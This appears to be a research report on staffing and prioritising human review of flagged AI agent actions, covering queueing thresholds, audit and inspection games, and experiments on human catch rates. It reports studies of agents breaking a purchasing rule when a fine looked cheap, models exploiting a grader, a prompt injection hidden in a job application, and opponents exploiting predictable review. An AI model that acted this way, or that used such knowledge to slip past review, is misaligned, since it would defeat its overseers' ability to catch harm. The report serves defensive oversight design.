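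The shadow price can also help decide whether to hire more reviewers. If the last flag the team reaches has a 0.1% chance of being a $10,000 mistake and takes three minutes to review, λ is about $3.33 a minute, or $200 an hour. Another reviewer at $60 an hour would pay for themselves. *L* is hard to estimate, since few organisations know what a deleted database would cost them. Even a rough division into reversible and irreversible actions would improve on treating all losses as equal.

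This ranking also assumes that unread actions run. If the system refuses them instead, a review can only gain the value *V* of a harmless action that would otherwise fail, at the risk of approving a harmful one:

gain from review = (1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*

For a flag with a 1.8% chance of being a $10,000 mistake, the second term is about $18. The review adds $3, so the flag is worth reading only if the action is worth more than about $21 to whoever wanted it. Reviewers in such a system should start with valuable actions that are probably harmless, which is close to the reverse of the order for a system that lets unread actions run.

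### Three thresholds for one monitor

In the running example, agents take 10 harmful actions a day and the two reviewers can read 960 flags. Suppose for now that they never make a mistake, that each flag takes the same time, and that unread actions run. The organisation can set its monitor at any of three thresholds:

| False-positive rate | Recall | Flags a day | Harmful among them | Caught, random order | Caught, highest scores first |
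|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 107 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 509 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 99% | 5,009 | 9.9 | 1.9 | about 9.1 |

Moving from 107 flags to 509 catches two more harmful actions a day and still leaves the reviewers with time to spare. Moving to 5,009 gives the highest recall but, if people read flags in random order, by far the worst protection, because the reviewers reach only 19% of the flags and so find 19% of the 9.9 harmful actions among them. When reviewers are overloaded, the number caught is the review capacity multiplied by the monitor's precision, which has dropped here from 1.8% to 0.2%.

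Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first removes almost all of this loss. The 509 flags that the stricter threshold would have raised come first, and they contain nine harmful actions. The reviewers then have time for 451 of the other 4,500 flags. Those 4,500 contain 0.9 harmful actions in total, so even if the scores gave no help within that group, the reviewers would find about 0.09 more. In this order, the lower threshold does no damage, but it raises ten times as many flags for very little gain.

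Lowering the threshold might not be worth much even with unlimited staff. Harmful actions occur at a rate of one in 5,000 among the 4,500 extra flags, so if each harmful action costs $10,000, each extra review prevents an average of $2 in harm and costs $3. If a harmful action cost $100,000, each review would prevent an average of $20 in harm, and the lower threshold would be worth using.

A threshold that produces 960 flags a day would use all of the reviewers' time, but queues grow very long as utilisation approaches 100%. Aiming for 720 flags a day keeps waits short. If recall rises evenly between the 0.5% and 5% thresholds, reviewers would catch about one fewer problem every three weeks with the lower target.

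A monitor made of yes-or-no rules may give every flag the same score, and the reviewers are then back to 1.9. Scores that are informative for one kind of work can also be useless for another. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as a confidence score. On two sets of mathematics problems, higher agreement meant higher accuracy. On medical exam questions, accuracy hardly changed with agreement until all 20 answers matched, and even then the better model was right only 79% of the time. Similarly, a risk score that ranks shell commands well may rank emails badly, and an overall accuracy figure might not show the difference.

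### Thresholds that move with the queue

Reviewers have to decide whether to spend time on a flag without knowing which flags will arrive later. One answer is to adjust the value placed on their time, and so the threshold, as the queue changes, with both rising when more flags are waiting.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models services that diagnose customers while others wait. The diagnostician runs a series of imperfect tests, and each result changes their belief about which of two types the customer is. In agent review, the tests might be reading a command, opening the file it changes, and looking through the rest of the session. The best policy is to keep testing while the belief is in a middle range and to decide once it leaves that range. Under some further conditions, the range narrows as the queue grows and as more tests are done, so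 a reviewer with many flags waiting should settle for less certainty.

Without a queue, the base rate matters only through the reviewer's current belief. Alizamir and colleagues found that when people are waiting, the range should also be narrower if the base rate makes the two types hard to tell apart in advance, presumably because the customers behind will need more tests too. In some cases the best decision even goes against the test results so far, which would be an awkward rule to give a reviewer who may later have to explain an approval.

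People don't follow such rules well on their own. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants ran too few tests when the queue was short and too many when it was long. Their accuracy was lower and their congestion costs were higher than under the best policy. This is a reason to put the adjustment in software, for example by raising the flag threshold automatically or showing reviewers a time limit that depends on the backlog.

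Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out how far the threshold should move when people check drafts written by AI. They assume that each hour of checking removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. A draft deserves checking if its chance of containing an error exceeds

θ / (κ × *K*)

where θ is the cost that an extra hour of checking imposes on everything else in the queue, κ measures how quickly checking removes risk, and *K* is the loss from an error that gets through. This is the shadow-price rule again, but θ now comes out of the queue itself. More checking lengthens the queue, a longer queue raises θ, and a higher θ reduces checking, until the three settle at a consistent level.

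In Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical example, a change in the mix of work makes risky drafts more common. The extra checking and rework push utilisation from 50% to 62%, and θ roughly triples. The threshold rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. Their formula for checking time implies that a draft with a 40% chance of error would get about 40 minutes of checking before the change and 6 minutes after it. Reviewers therefore check less as the work gets riskier. Bartolucci and Vivo stress that this can happen without laziness or loss of concentration, because checking less is the optimal response to a crowded queue.

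The size of the effect depends on how heavily errors and delays are weighted. In the example, an escaped error counts as only as bad as one task waiting four hours. If an error could destroy a customer's records while the other tasks in the queue merely ran late, *K* would be far larger and the threshold far lower. But when flags saturate the queue, we can't assume that delay only makes other tasks late, because reviewing one dangerous action takes time from another that may be just as dangerous.

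Saketos and colleagues give the most recent version of the queue-dependent rule. In each round, an AI answer arrives with a confidence level, and the system either accepts it or adds it to a queue for experts who are always right. Like Lykouris and Weng's rule for social media posts, theirs compares the expected loss from an error with the burden that another review would place on later items, but it also counts the cost of the review itself.

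The main experiments assigned a penalty of 1 to each error, 0.25 to each review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting item. If waiting carried no penalty, the system should defer any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. The paper's formula accounts for the queue and puts the threshold at about 31% or higher, even when no items are waiting. Rules that ignored the queue did much worse whenever experts were slow enough for a backlog to form, but were at no disadvantage when every review finished before the next answer arrived.

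The system also has to learn how reliable each confidence level is, using only the answers it sends to experts. A few lucky early results can make a confidence level look safer than it is. The system then stops sending those answers for review, so it can't correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate of reliability until enough reviews have come back. On the medical questions, a rule that treated the confidence scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best method. A monitor for agents has the same problem with the actions it doesn't flag, and it would learn much more slowly because harmful examples are so rare.

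Waiting does less harm when the agent has other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) defines a price of attention for two agents that both need an answer from the same person. The price is the expected loss from postponing the less important of the two tasks. It falls as the agents have more work they can do without an answer, because the person is then more likely to answer both before either has to stop. Letting an agent carry on with unaffected steps while one action waits therefore saves the agent's time and lowers the price of attention, which permits a lower flag threshold.

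### Deciding who reviews what

So far *q*, the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action, has been the same for every reviewer. In a real team, one person may be good at spotting a bad database command and another at spotting a fraudulent payment. In *learning to defer*, researchers train systems to predict when a person will do better than the machine, and some methods also predict which person.

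Without a limit on workload, a system that assigns cases to reviewers would send everything to the best one. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DeCCaF to prevent this. One model estimates whether a case is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. An optimisation program then assigns cases in batches, giving each analyst no more than they can handle that day. Earlier methods generally needed every analyst's opinion on every training case, but DeCCaF needs only one opinion per case, which is what a company's ordinary records contain.

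Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and they tested DeCCaF on simulated applications for bank accounts. A monitor flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the flags. The six test scenarios combined two flagging rates with three ratios between the cost of a missed fraud and the cost of a wrongly rejected customer. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In the scenario with the lower flagging rate and the middle cost ratio, the cost was 3.4 units per 100 flags, compared with 3.63 for an earlier learning method and 4.0 for random assignment.

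DeCCaF clearly outperformed the earlier method in five scenarios. In the sixth, it was no better than assigning flags at random, and its estimates of who would be right were worse than guessing. The analysts were computer programs whose errors followed a formula, and real analysts may be harder or easier to predict. Alves and colleagues also point out that the best analysts would tend to receive the hardest cases, so their error rates would look worse than other analysts'. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so they can be compared fairly.

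### Reviewers who tire

DeCCaF treats a day's capacity as a hard limit and assumes that reviews are equally good up to the last case. Turan's simulation replaces the hard limit with a decline, in which a reviewer is perfect for a set number of reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. Past that number, each extra flag takes time and also makes every later review worse.

Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were chosen to be difficult, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text or an alarming command that was actually harmless. Turan then assigned a cost to each decision the monitor could make:

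| Label | Monitor lets it run | Monitor sends it to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If an action is either safe or should be blocked, these penalties justify sending it to a reviewer whenever the chance that it should be blocked is above 2%. A quarter of the test actions should have been blocked, and the monitor, a language model backed by some fixed rules, couldn't reliably tell them from the rest. The policy with the lowest total penalty was therefore to send almost everything to a reviewer. Turan notes that a ratio less extreme than 50 to 1 would change this result.

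That calculation charges the same small amount for the first review and the hundredth. Once the simulated reviewer tires, sending everything is no longer best:

| Reviews before reliability falls | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the monitor sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

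"Dangerous" here covers the 83 of 125 actions that need approval or should be blocked. The losses at the best share are high partly because the monitor performs poorly on such a difficult set. The study had no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested how far reviewers would agree on the labels by using three AI personas, told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The personas agreed only moderately. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so the number of dangerous actions depends on who is judging.

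Here too, part of the harm from sending too many actions for review comes from reading them in a poor order. On the same fatigue curve with a capacity of 25, a reviewer who was sent everything but saw all 83 dangerous actions first would let about 37% of them through, compared with 42% at the best threshold, because the reviewer would be most tired when reading the safe actions. No real monitor, including this one, ranks actions that well.

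A system can also change its threshold as the reviewer tires. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, called FALCON. The simulated reviewer improves over the first few cases, then declines along an S-shaped curve. FALCON counts the cases the reviewer has handled and learns by trial and error which cases to send next. To keep the total within a budget, training penalizes each case sent and raises the penalty when the system sends too many. This penalty acts as the shadow price, but the system learns it instead of calculating it.

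Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, in sessions of 100 or 200, and averaged accuracy over different divisions of the work between person and AI. FALCON scored highest on all four, by about one to three percentage points. On one set they also varied how quickly the person tired. FALCON's lead over the next-best method grew from less than a point when the person stayed sharp (79.6% against 78.8%) to five points when the person tired quickly (72.4% against 67.4%). These figures are for systems trained on the same fatigue pattern they later faced, but FALCON also led when the pattern was new to it.

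The simulated person's errors depended only on how many cases they had seen, so a difficult image tired them no more than an easy one. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, who went from catching 78% of cancers to 66% over 100 mammogram readings, and FALCON still did best.

That curve is much gentler than Turan's, where reliability falls by 80 points within 40 reviews, and the difference matters for the threshold. Suppose a reviewer of Turan's 125 actions started at 78% reliability and lost 0.12 points with each review. Their average reliability would be about 70.5% if they read all 125 actions and about 73% if they read only 80. Leaving the other 45 unread would therefore catch more dangerous actions overall only if those 45 contained fewer than about 4% of the dangerous ones.

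## What game theory says about opponents who exploit limited review

The queueing and decision models so far assume that the review policy doesn't affect the number and kind of harmful actions. That is reasonable when an agent misreads an instruction, but less so when someone wants the harm to happen, such as a fraudster, an employee misusing the company's agents, or an outsider who has gained influence over one. Such a person can learn which actions reviewers tend to read and adapt, so the volume and mix of flags come to depend on the review policy. A policy that would have worked best on last month's records may therefore do badly next month. Game theory accounts for this by working out each side's best choice given what the other will do.

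### The inspection game

In an inspection game, an inspector can't check everything, and an inspectee gains from breaking a rule if nobody notices. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies the idea to arms-control treaties and train tickets. Suppose an undetected violation gains the inspectee *g*, a detected one costs *P*, and obeying the rule is worth zero. If the inspector detects violations with probability *p*, a violation is worth on average

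(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *P*

which is zero or less when

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *P*)

With *g* = 1 and *P* = 9, the threshold is 10%. At exactly 10% the inspectee is indifferent, so an inspector would want to go slightly above it.

The threshold depends heavily on the penalty, *P*. If *P* falls to 1, the threshold rises to 50%, and if *P* is zero, only certain detection deters. A system that refuses a flagged action but lets the agent carry on imposes a penalty close to zero. Suspending the account behind the agent would raise *P* and reduce the review needed for deterrence.

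The formula concerns the chance of detection, which is lower than the chance of review. Reviewers who recognise only half of the harmful actions they read would have to read 20% of all harmful actions to detect 10%. Deterrence can still require far less capacity than catching every harmful action. In the overloaded example, where the two reviewers can't read every flag, a harmful action has a 57% chance of detection if they choose flags at random. That is well above 10%, though it is poor protection against accidents.

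Random checks on all actions, flagged or not, are much weaker. In the original example of 100,000 actions a day, if reviewers used all 960 of their daily reviews on such checks, they would see only about 1% of actions. This would deter an opponent only if the penalty for being caught were more than a hundred times the gain.

Ticket inspection in Munich partly fits the theory. A passenger who doesn't buy a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine, so the share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. Avenhaus reports that Munich's figures roughly matched this. The model also predicts that fines will cover the cost of inspection, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks weren't purely random.

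Some passengers always cheat in this model, because if nobody did, inspection would waste money, the inspectors would stop, and cheating would become worthwhile again. An inspector can break this cycle by announcing a policy and sticking to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. Sticking to the policy may be the hard part for a review team, because random checks that deter everyone find nothing, and a manager looking for savings could easily mistake them for waste.

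### Dividing review among several targets

Hospitals have used something like an "execute unless flagged" system for years. According to *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), they give staff broad access to patient records because care is urgent, software flags suspicious access, and auditors later examine a subset. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses this setting to model an auditor who must divide attention among many possible violations.

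In an invented example, the monitor raises 100 flags of type A and 100 of type B each day, and reviewers can read 60 in total. The opponent gains 4 from an undetected type A violation and 1 from an undetected type B violation, and loses 6 if a violation of either type is detected. The monitor flags every violation, and reviewers choose flags at random within each type and judge them all correctly.

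| Reviews of A and B | Opponent's average gain from A | Opponent's average gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 0 (most severe first) | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| 30 and 30 (equal shares) | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| 42 and 18 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Only the last division makes both violations unprofitable. Reading the most severe type first leaves type B with no protection, and equal shares give type A too few reviews to deter a violation of its value. With fewer than 55 reviews a day, no division would deter both.

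Blocki and colleagues let the auditor choose the punishment as well as the audit probabilities. Harsh punishment also does harm, such as creating a fearful workplace. The auditor commits to a policy, and the adversary, who knows it, attacks whichever target offers the greatest benefit. For each target, their algorithm computes the best policy for the auditor under which the adversary would attack that target, then selects the best of these policies. In general, every target that receives some auditing ends up equally attractive to the adversary. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some of the targets.

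Schlenker, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, apply similar reasoning to security alerts, using a scenario they developed with the US Air Force. Thousands of alerts remain each day after automatic screening. Analysts differ in speed and in which attacks they recognise well. The attacker knows the assignment policy and chooses which system to attack and how. The researchers first calculate how many alerts of each category each analyst should handle on average, then search for a way to randomise among whole-number assignments that comes close to those averages.

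In randomly generated games with four types of alert, the game-theoretic policy led to smaller average losses than two simpler policies. The defender lost between 1 and 10 from an undetected attack and nothing from a detected one. The average loss was 7.52 under the game-theoretic policy, 9.09 when analysts took the highest-priority alerts first, and 9.65 under random allocation. The game-theoretic policy reduced the loss by 17% compared with taking the highest-priority alerts first. A loss of 7.52 is still large, and better assignment can't make up for a severe shortage of analysts.

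*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses data from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open records about 1.8 million times on a workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. The paper tests a policy in which the auditor randomly orders the alert types each time and caps the review time for each type. On a sample of the hospital's logs, this policy deterred every modelled employee once auditors could review 90 alerts a day, less than a quarter of the sample's daily average. Reviewing the most damaging types first did very badly because employees could predict what the auditors would skip. Yan and colleagues chose the employees' gains and penalties themselves, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the exact share of alerts that auditors had to review.

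These models have only one round. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who sees which alerts remain unread and chooses again in each period. The method starts with simple policies for both sides, trains a neural network to find each side's best reply to the other's current mix of policies, adds those replies to the mix, and repeats. In a test built on recorded network traffic, ordinary activity raised about 92,000 false alerts every half hour, and in one setting the defender could investigate 1,000. The trained policy did about 50% better than spreading reviews evenly over alert types, and the detection software's built-in priorities did worst.

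In tests on credit-card fraud, the trained policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives. Two earlier game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse than spreading the budget evenly, because they planned for one period while the attacker planned for several. One of them beat the trained policy by 8% when the attacker was less sophisticated and the defender's budget was small. A policy designed for the wrong opponent can therefore do worse than a simple one, although misjudging the attacker's resources made little difference in these tests.

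All of this assumes that the number of possible violators stays the same. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a benefits agency with a fixed audit budget and many claimants who may lie. Suppose the top benefit is $1,000, the next is $800, and a claimant caught lying loses $2,000. If all 10,000 claimants ask for the top benefit and the agency can audit 1,000 of them, each has a 10% chance of losing $2,000. That expected loss of $200 cancels the extra $200 from lying, so nobody gains by being the only one to tell the truth. Universal lying can therefore persist if the agency can audit 1,000 claimants or fewer.

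The critical budget grows in proportion to the number of claimants and shrinks in proportion to the penalty. A surge of claims can therefore remove deterrence for everyone at once. This danger is relevant to the fraud against US unemployment insurance in 2020. A company that doubles its agents without adding reviewers runs a similar risk if people control those agents and know how little of the agents' work is now reviewed.

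### Defences and their costs to honest users

Reviewers can use risk scores and still make their selection unpredictable. In the overloaded example, reviewers who take the highest scores first still have time for about a quarter of the lower-scoring half. If they choose that quarter at random, every flag has at least a 25% chance of review. They would miss a few bad actions they could otherwise have caught if scores were informative within the lower half. Honest users would also sometimes have a low-risk action delayed for no reason they can see.

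Random checks of unflagged actions also take reviewers' time away from flagged ones. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) counts these audits against the same review budget as other manual work, which keeps that tradeoff visible. The audits may be most useful for measuring what the monitor misses.

Yan and colleagues' caps on each type of alert work like the allowance for each source discussed earlier. If each agent could use at most 10 of the 40 reviews available each hour, a burst of 60 flags from one agent would leave 30 reviews an hour for the other 21.2 flags. But a team with a good reason for 60 flags, such as moving a large database, would wait six hours instead of an hour and a half. The system also has to hold or refuse flagged actions above the limit, because letting them run would give the busiest source the least oversight.

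Reserving capacity for the most severe flags makes other flags wait longer, and queueing theory can estimate by how much. Suppose 4 of the 21.2 flags an hour are severe, and one of the two reviewers handles only those. Severe flags then wait less than a minute on average. The other 17.2 go to a single reviewer who is busy 86% of the time, and their mean wait rises from 1.2 minutes to about 18. Letting the reserved reviewer take ordinary flags when idle would remove much of this added wait, though a severe flag would then sometimes wait for a review to finish. The poor results for severity-first rules are a reason to reserve only part of the team's time and spread the rest over other flags.

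If agents slow down as the backlog grows, higher volume doesn't lower the chance of detection. Agents would have to run at a little under half speed to bring 63.6 flags an hour down to 30, which two reviewers can handle comfortably. Slowing every agent would also delay honest users who didn't cause the backlog, and an opponent may want that disruption. Slowing the sources causing the backlog first would be fairer and would give an opponent less to gain.

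### Whether penalties affect an AI agent

A person behind a harmful action can be penalized, but penalties may not work on an agent acting on its own. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment would deter them. Giving agents these values could make things worse, because an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

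*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how agents respond to stated penalties. Twelve language models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a rule that required environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the rule was stated as a command with no mention of a fine. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. A likely fine of $7,200 brought it back to 100%. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied in every trial under the command, with or without the $2,400 fine.

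Deterrence theory explains why the small fine failed, since breaking the rule was cheaper on average. It doesn't explain why compliance was higher with no fine at all. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that the fine led agents to weigh the cost of breaking the rule instead of treating it as a prohibition. Each condition had at most 25 trials, so the percentages are rough, but a drop from 100% to 34% is too large to be noise. The company would have paid the fine, so the experiment measures how agents weigh their employer's costs and gives little evidence about whether they would avoid a penalty aimed at themselves. The result does suggest caution about telling an agent that review is rare.

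Penalties can also work through training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models to score well with an imperfect automated grader, audited a random share of their answers with a better grader, and penalized answers that had exploited the first grader's weaknesses. They kept the audit rate multiplied by the penalty constant, so under the simplest economic theory every combination should deter equally. Frequent audits with small penalties worked better. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time when training audited 20% of answers, 67.2% when it audited 2% with a penalty ten times as large, and 66.6% with no audits. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because rare, very large penalties made the training signal erratic. The penalties worked by changing the models' parameters, so a reviewer's findings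 would affect a deployed agent this way only if developers used them in later training.

If an agent ignores penalties, the 10% rule no longer applies, and reviewing 10% of its violations at random catches about 10% of them. The case for unpredictable review still partly holds, because an agent could favour actions that reviewers never read. In the tests by Schlenker and colleagues and by Tong and colleagues, detection stopped an attack but carried no further penalty. The advantage of their methods over fixed priorities therefore didn't depend on fear of punishment, unlike Yan and colleagues' finding that every employee gave up.

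Detection can also prevent later harm if someone then pauses the agent. If each violation has a 10% chance of detection, an agent that keeps committing them has a 65% chance of being caught within ten, and on average it commits nine undetected violations first. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, model this kind of delay by making the inspector's loss grow steadily until detection. *Timely inspection and deterrence* instead sets a critical time by which the inspector must find a violation, which is closer to a veto window. Detecting a later violation doesn't restore a customer's records if the first one deleted the only copy.

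## Experiments on how well people catch dangerous actions

The decision models need a value for *q*, the chance that a reviewer who looks at a harmful action stops it. Some assume that reviewers never make mistakes, and the examples above mostly used 90%. Experiments with people usually find lower values, ranging from under 10% to about 75%. The reasons for that spread matter more to a review team than any single figure.

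### One dangerous prompt in a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

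Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also did worst on the commands that the classifier allowed, where a second check would have been most useful, stopping only 5% of them.

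Given the sample size, the 13.6% is accurate to about two percentage points for similar people in a similar setting, but it is less clear how far it applies elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people might reasonably worry less about a deletion in a test environment. However, higher stakes don't reliably make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, the 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving agents' actions without close review more often than the other developers did, for six of seven types of action.

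Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result to support making auto mode the default. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which offers some protection, but the 89% still depends on which commands the study used. A classifier built to block destructive actions should do well on obvious ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so readers can't tell testers who failed to recognise danger from those who had stopped reading.

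The study's biggest limitation for this report is that it tested approve-first prompts. Nothing marked the dangerous prompt as suspicious, whereas a specialist reading a short list of flags knows that something triggered each one. If flag reviewers also caught only 13.6%, they would stop about 1.2 of the 9 harmful actions flagged each day in the running example. They would probably catch more, but we can't tell from this study how many more.

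### When judging is the whole job

Permission prompts interrupted the testers' other work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation with 303 people. Each person did three tasks with the help of agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, and every task contained an attack. In one task, a hidden instruction in a job application led the agent to change its ranking of the candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

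In other experiments, people had little to do except judge the agent. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 proposed actions each. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set, and sometimes this was clear only from earlier steps. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a person whose approval prompt describes only the last step would see no sign of a problem.

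In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested.

Two further studies looked at finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect in two of the tasks, and a defect that made the tests fail in two others. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

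| Experiment | People's main task | Bad items among those they saw | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, with a basic disclaimer | Finishing a task with an agent's help | All | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | Coding | One prompt in a session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Producing code that meets a specification | Two silent defects in six tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Approving or denying actions | Half | 45% |
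| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | Judging answers | Half | 54% |
| Yan, approving every action | Supervising an assistant | 7 of 18 | about 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | Approving or denying actions | Half | 76% |

The two lowest rates come from people who were busy with something else. This suggests that reviewers who do nothing but review may do better, though the experiments differ in many other ways. The higher rates are less encouraging because a third to half of the items those people saw were bad, whereas a reviewer in the running example would see one bad item in about 57 flags.

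What the screen shows also affects how many dangerous actions reviewers catch. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups different displays. The first saw a short description of the action, and the second also saw its exact details. The third also saw the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps, which raised the catch rate to 68% and the median decision time from 16 seconds to 39. The fourth saw the same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated in a sentence. They caught 76% and took 33 seconds. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this last improvement, but the gain from more information was much larger.

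The best display raised the catch rate by 31 points over the ordinary prompt, while refusals of harmless actions rose from 8% to 14%, so people weren't simply refusing everything. If these rates held for the 509 flags in the running example, reviewers with the best display would stop about 7 of the 9 harmful actions and refuse about 71 harmless ones, compared with 4 and about 42 with the ordinary prompt.

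A clearer display can also make people wrongly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an interface that listed the task's requirements, ticked those the agent believed it had met, and linked each to its evidence. Participants worked slightly faster but caught no more wrong answers. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the standard interface. The ticks came from the agent's own reasoning, so they included requirements it had wrongly judged as met. Hossain and colleagues based their design on a separate record of what the agent did, which avoids this problem. The study had only 12 participants, so the effect on confidence is uncertain, but a flag review screen that displays the agent's explanation could easily have the same fault.

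### Consent against exception

Long before language models, researchers used simulated drones to compare requiring approval before each action (management by consent) with executing actions unless a person objects (management by exception). In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had operators control several vehicles in a search for targets. Management by consent clearly outperformed both manual control and management by exception. In a later experiment at MIT, each operator supervised four drones on a tight schedule, and management by exception did best on several measures. Related work there found signs of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. One possible explanation for the different results is that management by exception saves time, which helps most when operators are very busy, but makes the automation's mistakes harder to catch.

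Consent helps only if people understand what they are agreeing to. Olson and Sarter tested this with airline pilots in a 2001 simulator study. Each descent contained a conflict, either between the goals in an air traffic control instruction or between the instruction and how the automation would carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation continue, especially when they were short of time.

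Yan's experiment compared three ways of overseeing AI agents. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four consequences, such as spending money. Human approval blocked about 60% of the overreach, model review about 54%, and the rules about 40%. The gap between human approval and model review could be due to chance. In Anthropic's study, the classifier did far better than people. But the commands in that study were dangerous in themselves, whereas actions in Yan's experiment counted as overreach only because the user hadn't asked for them.

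Participants who set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the system sent most of the overreach back to them for a decision. They approved most of it. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so fewer interruptions alone didn't make them more careful. The groups differed in several respects, and Yan doesn't claim to have isolated the reason.

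Other designs move the decision to a different point in the task. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four strategies with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping those actions once they appeared. Approving a plan may therefore reduce the number of harmful actions without raising *q*.

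*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks at chosen points during a task with a single check at the end. Among 48 participants, the intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% preferred them. Intermediate checks save time because the agent has less work to redo after a mistake. But the participants knew they were there to find and repair errors, which probably made them more alert than someone approving an agent's routine work.

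People can also watch an agent continuously. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who could observe, approve or veto an agent's steps on web pages designed to manipulate users. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, supervision helped people avoid the manipulative designs but narrowed their attention and added to their mental effort.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that rarity alone can make people miss things. Their volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, even though the task and the images were otherwise the same. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

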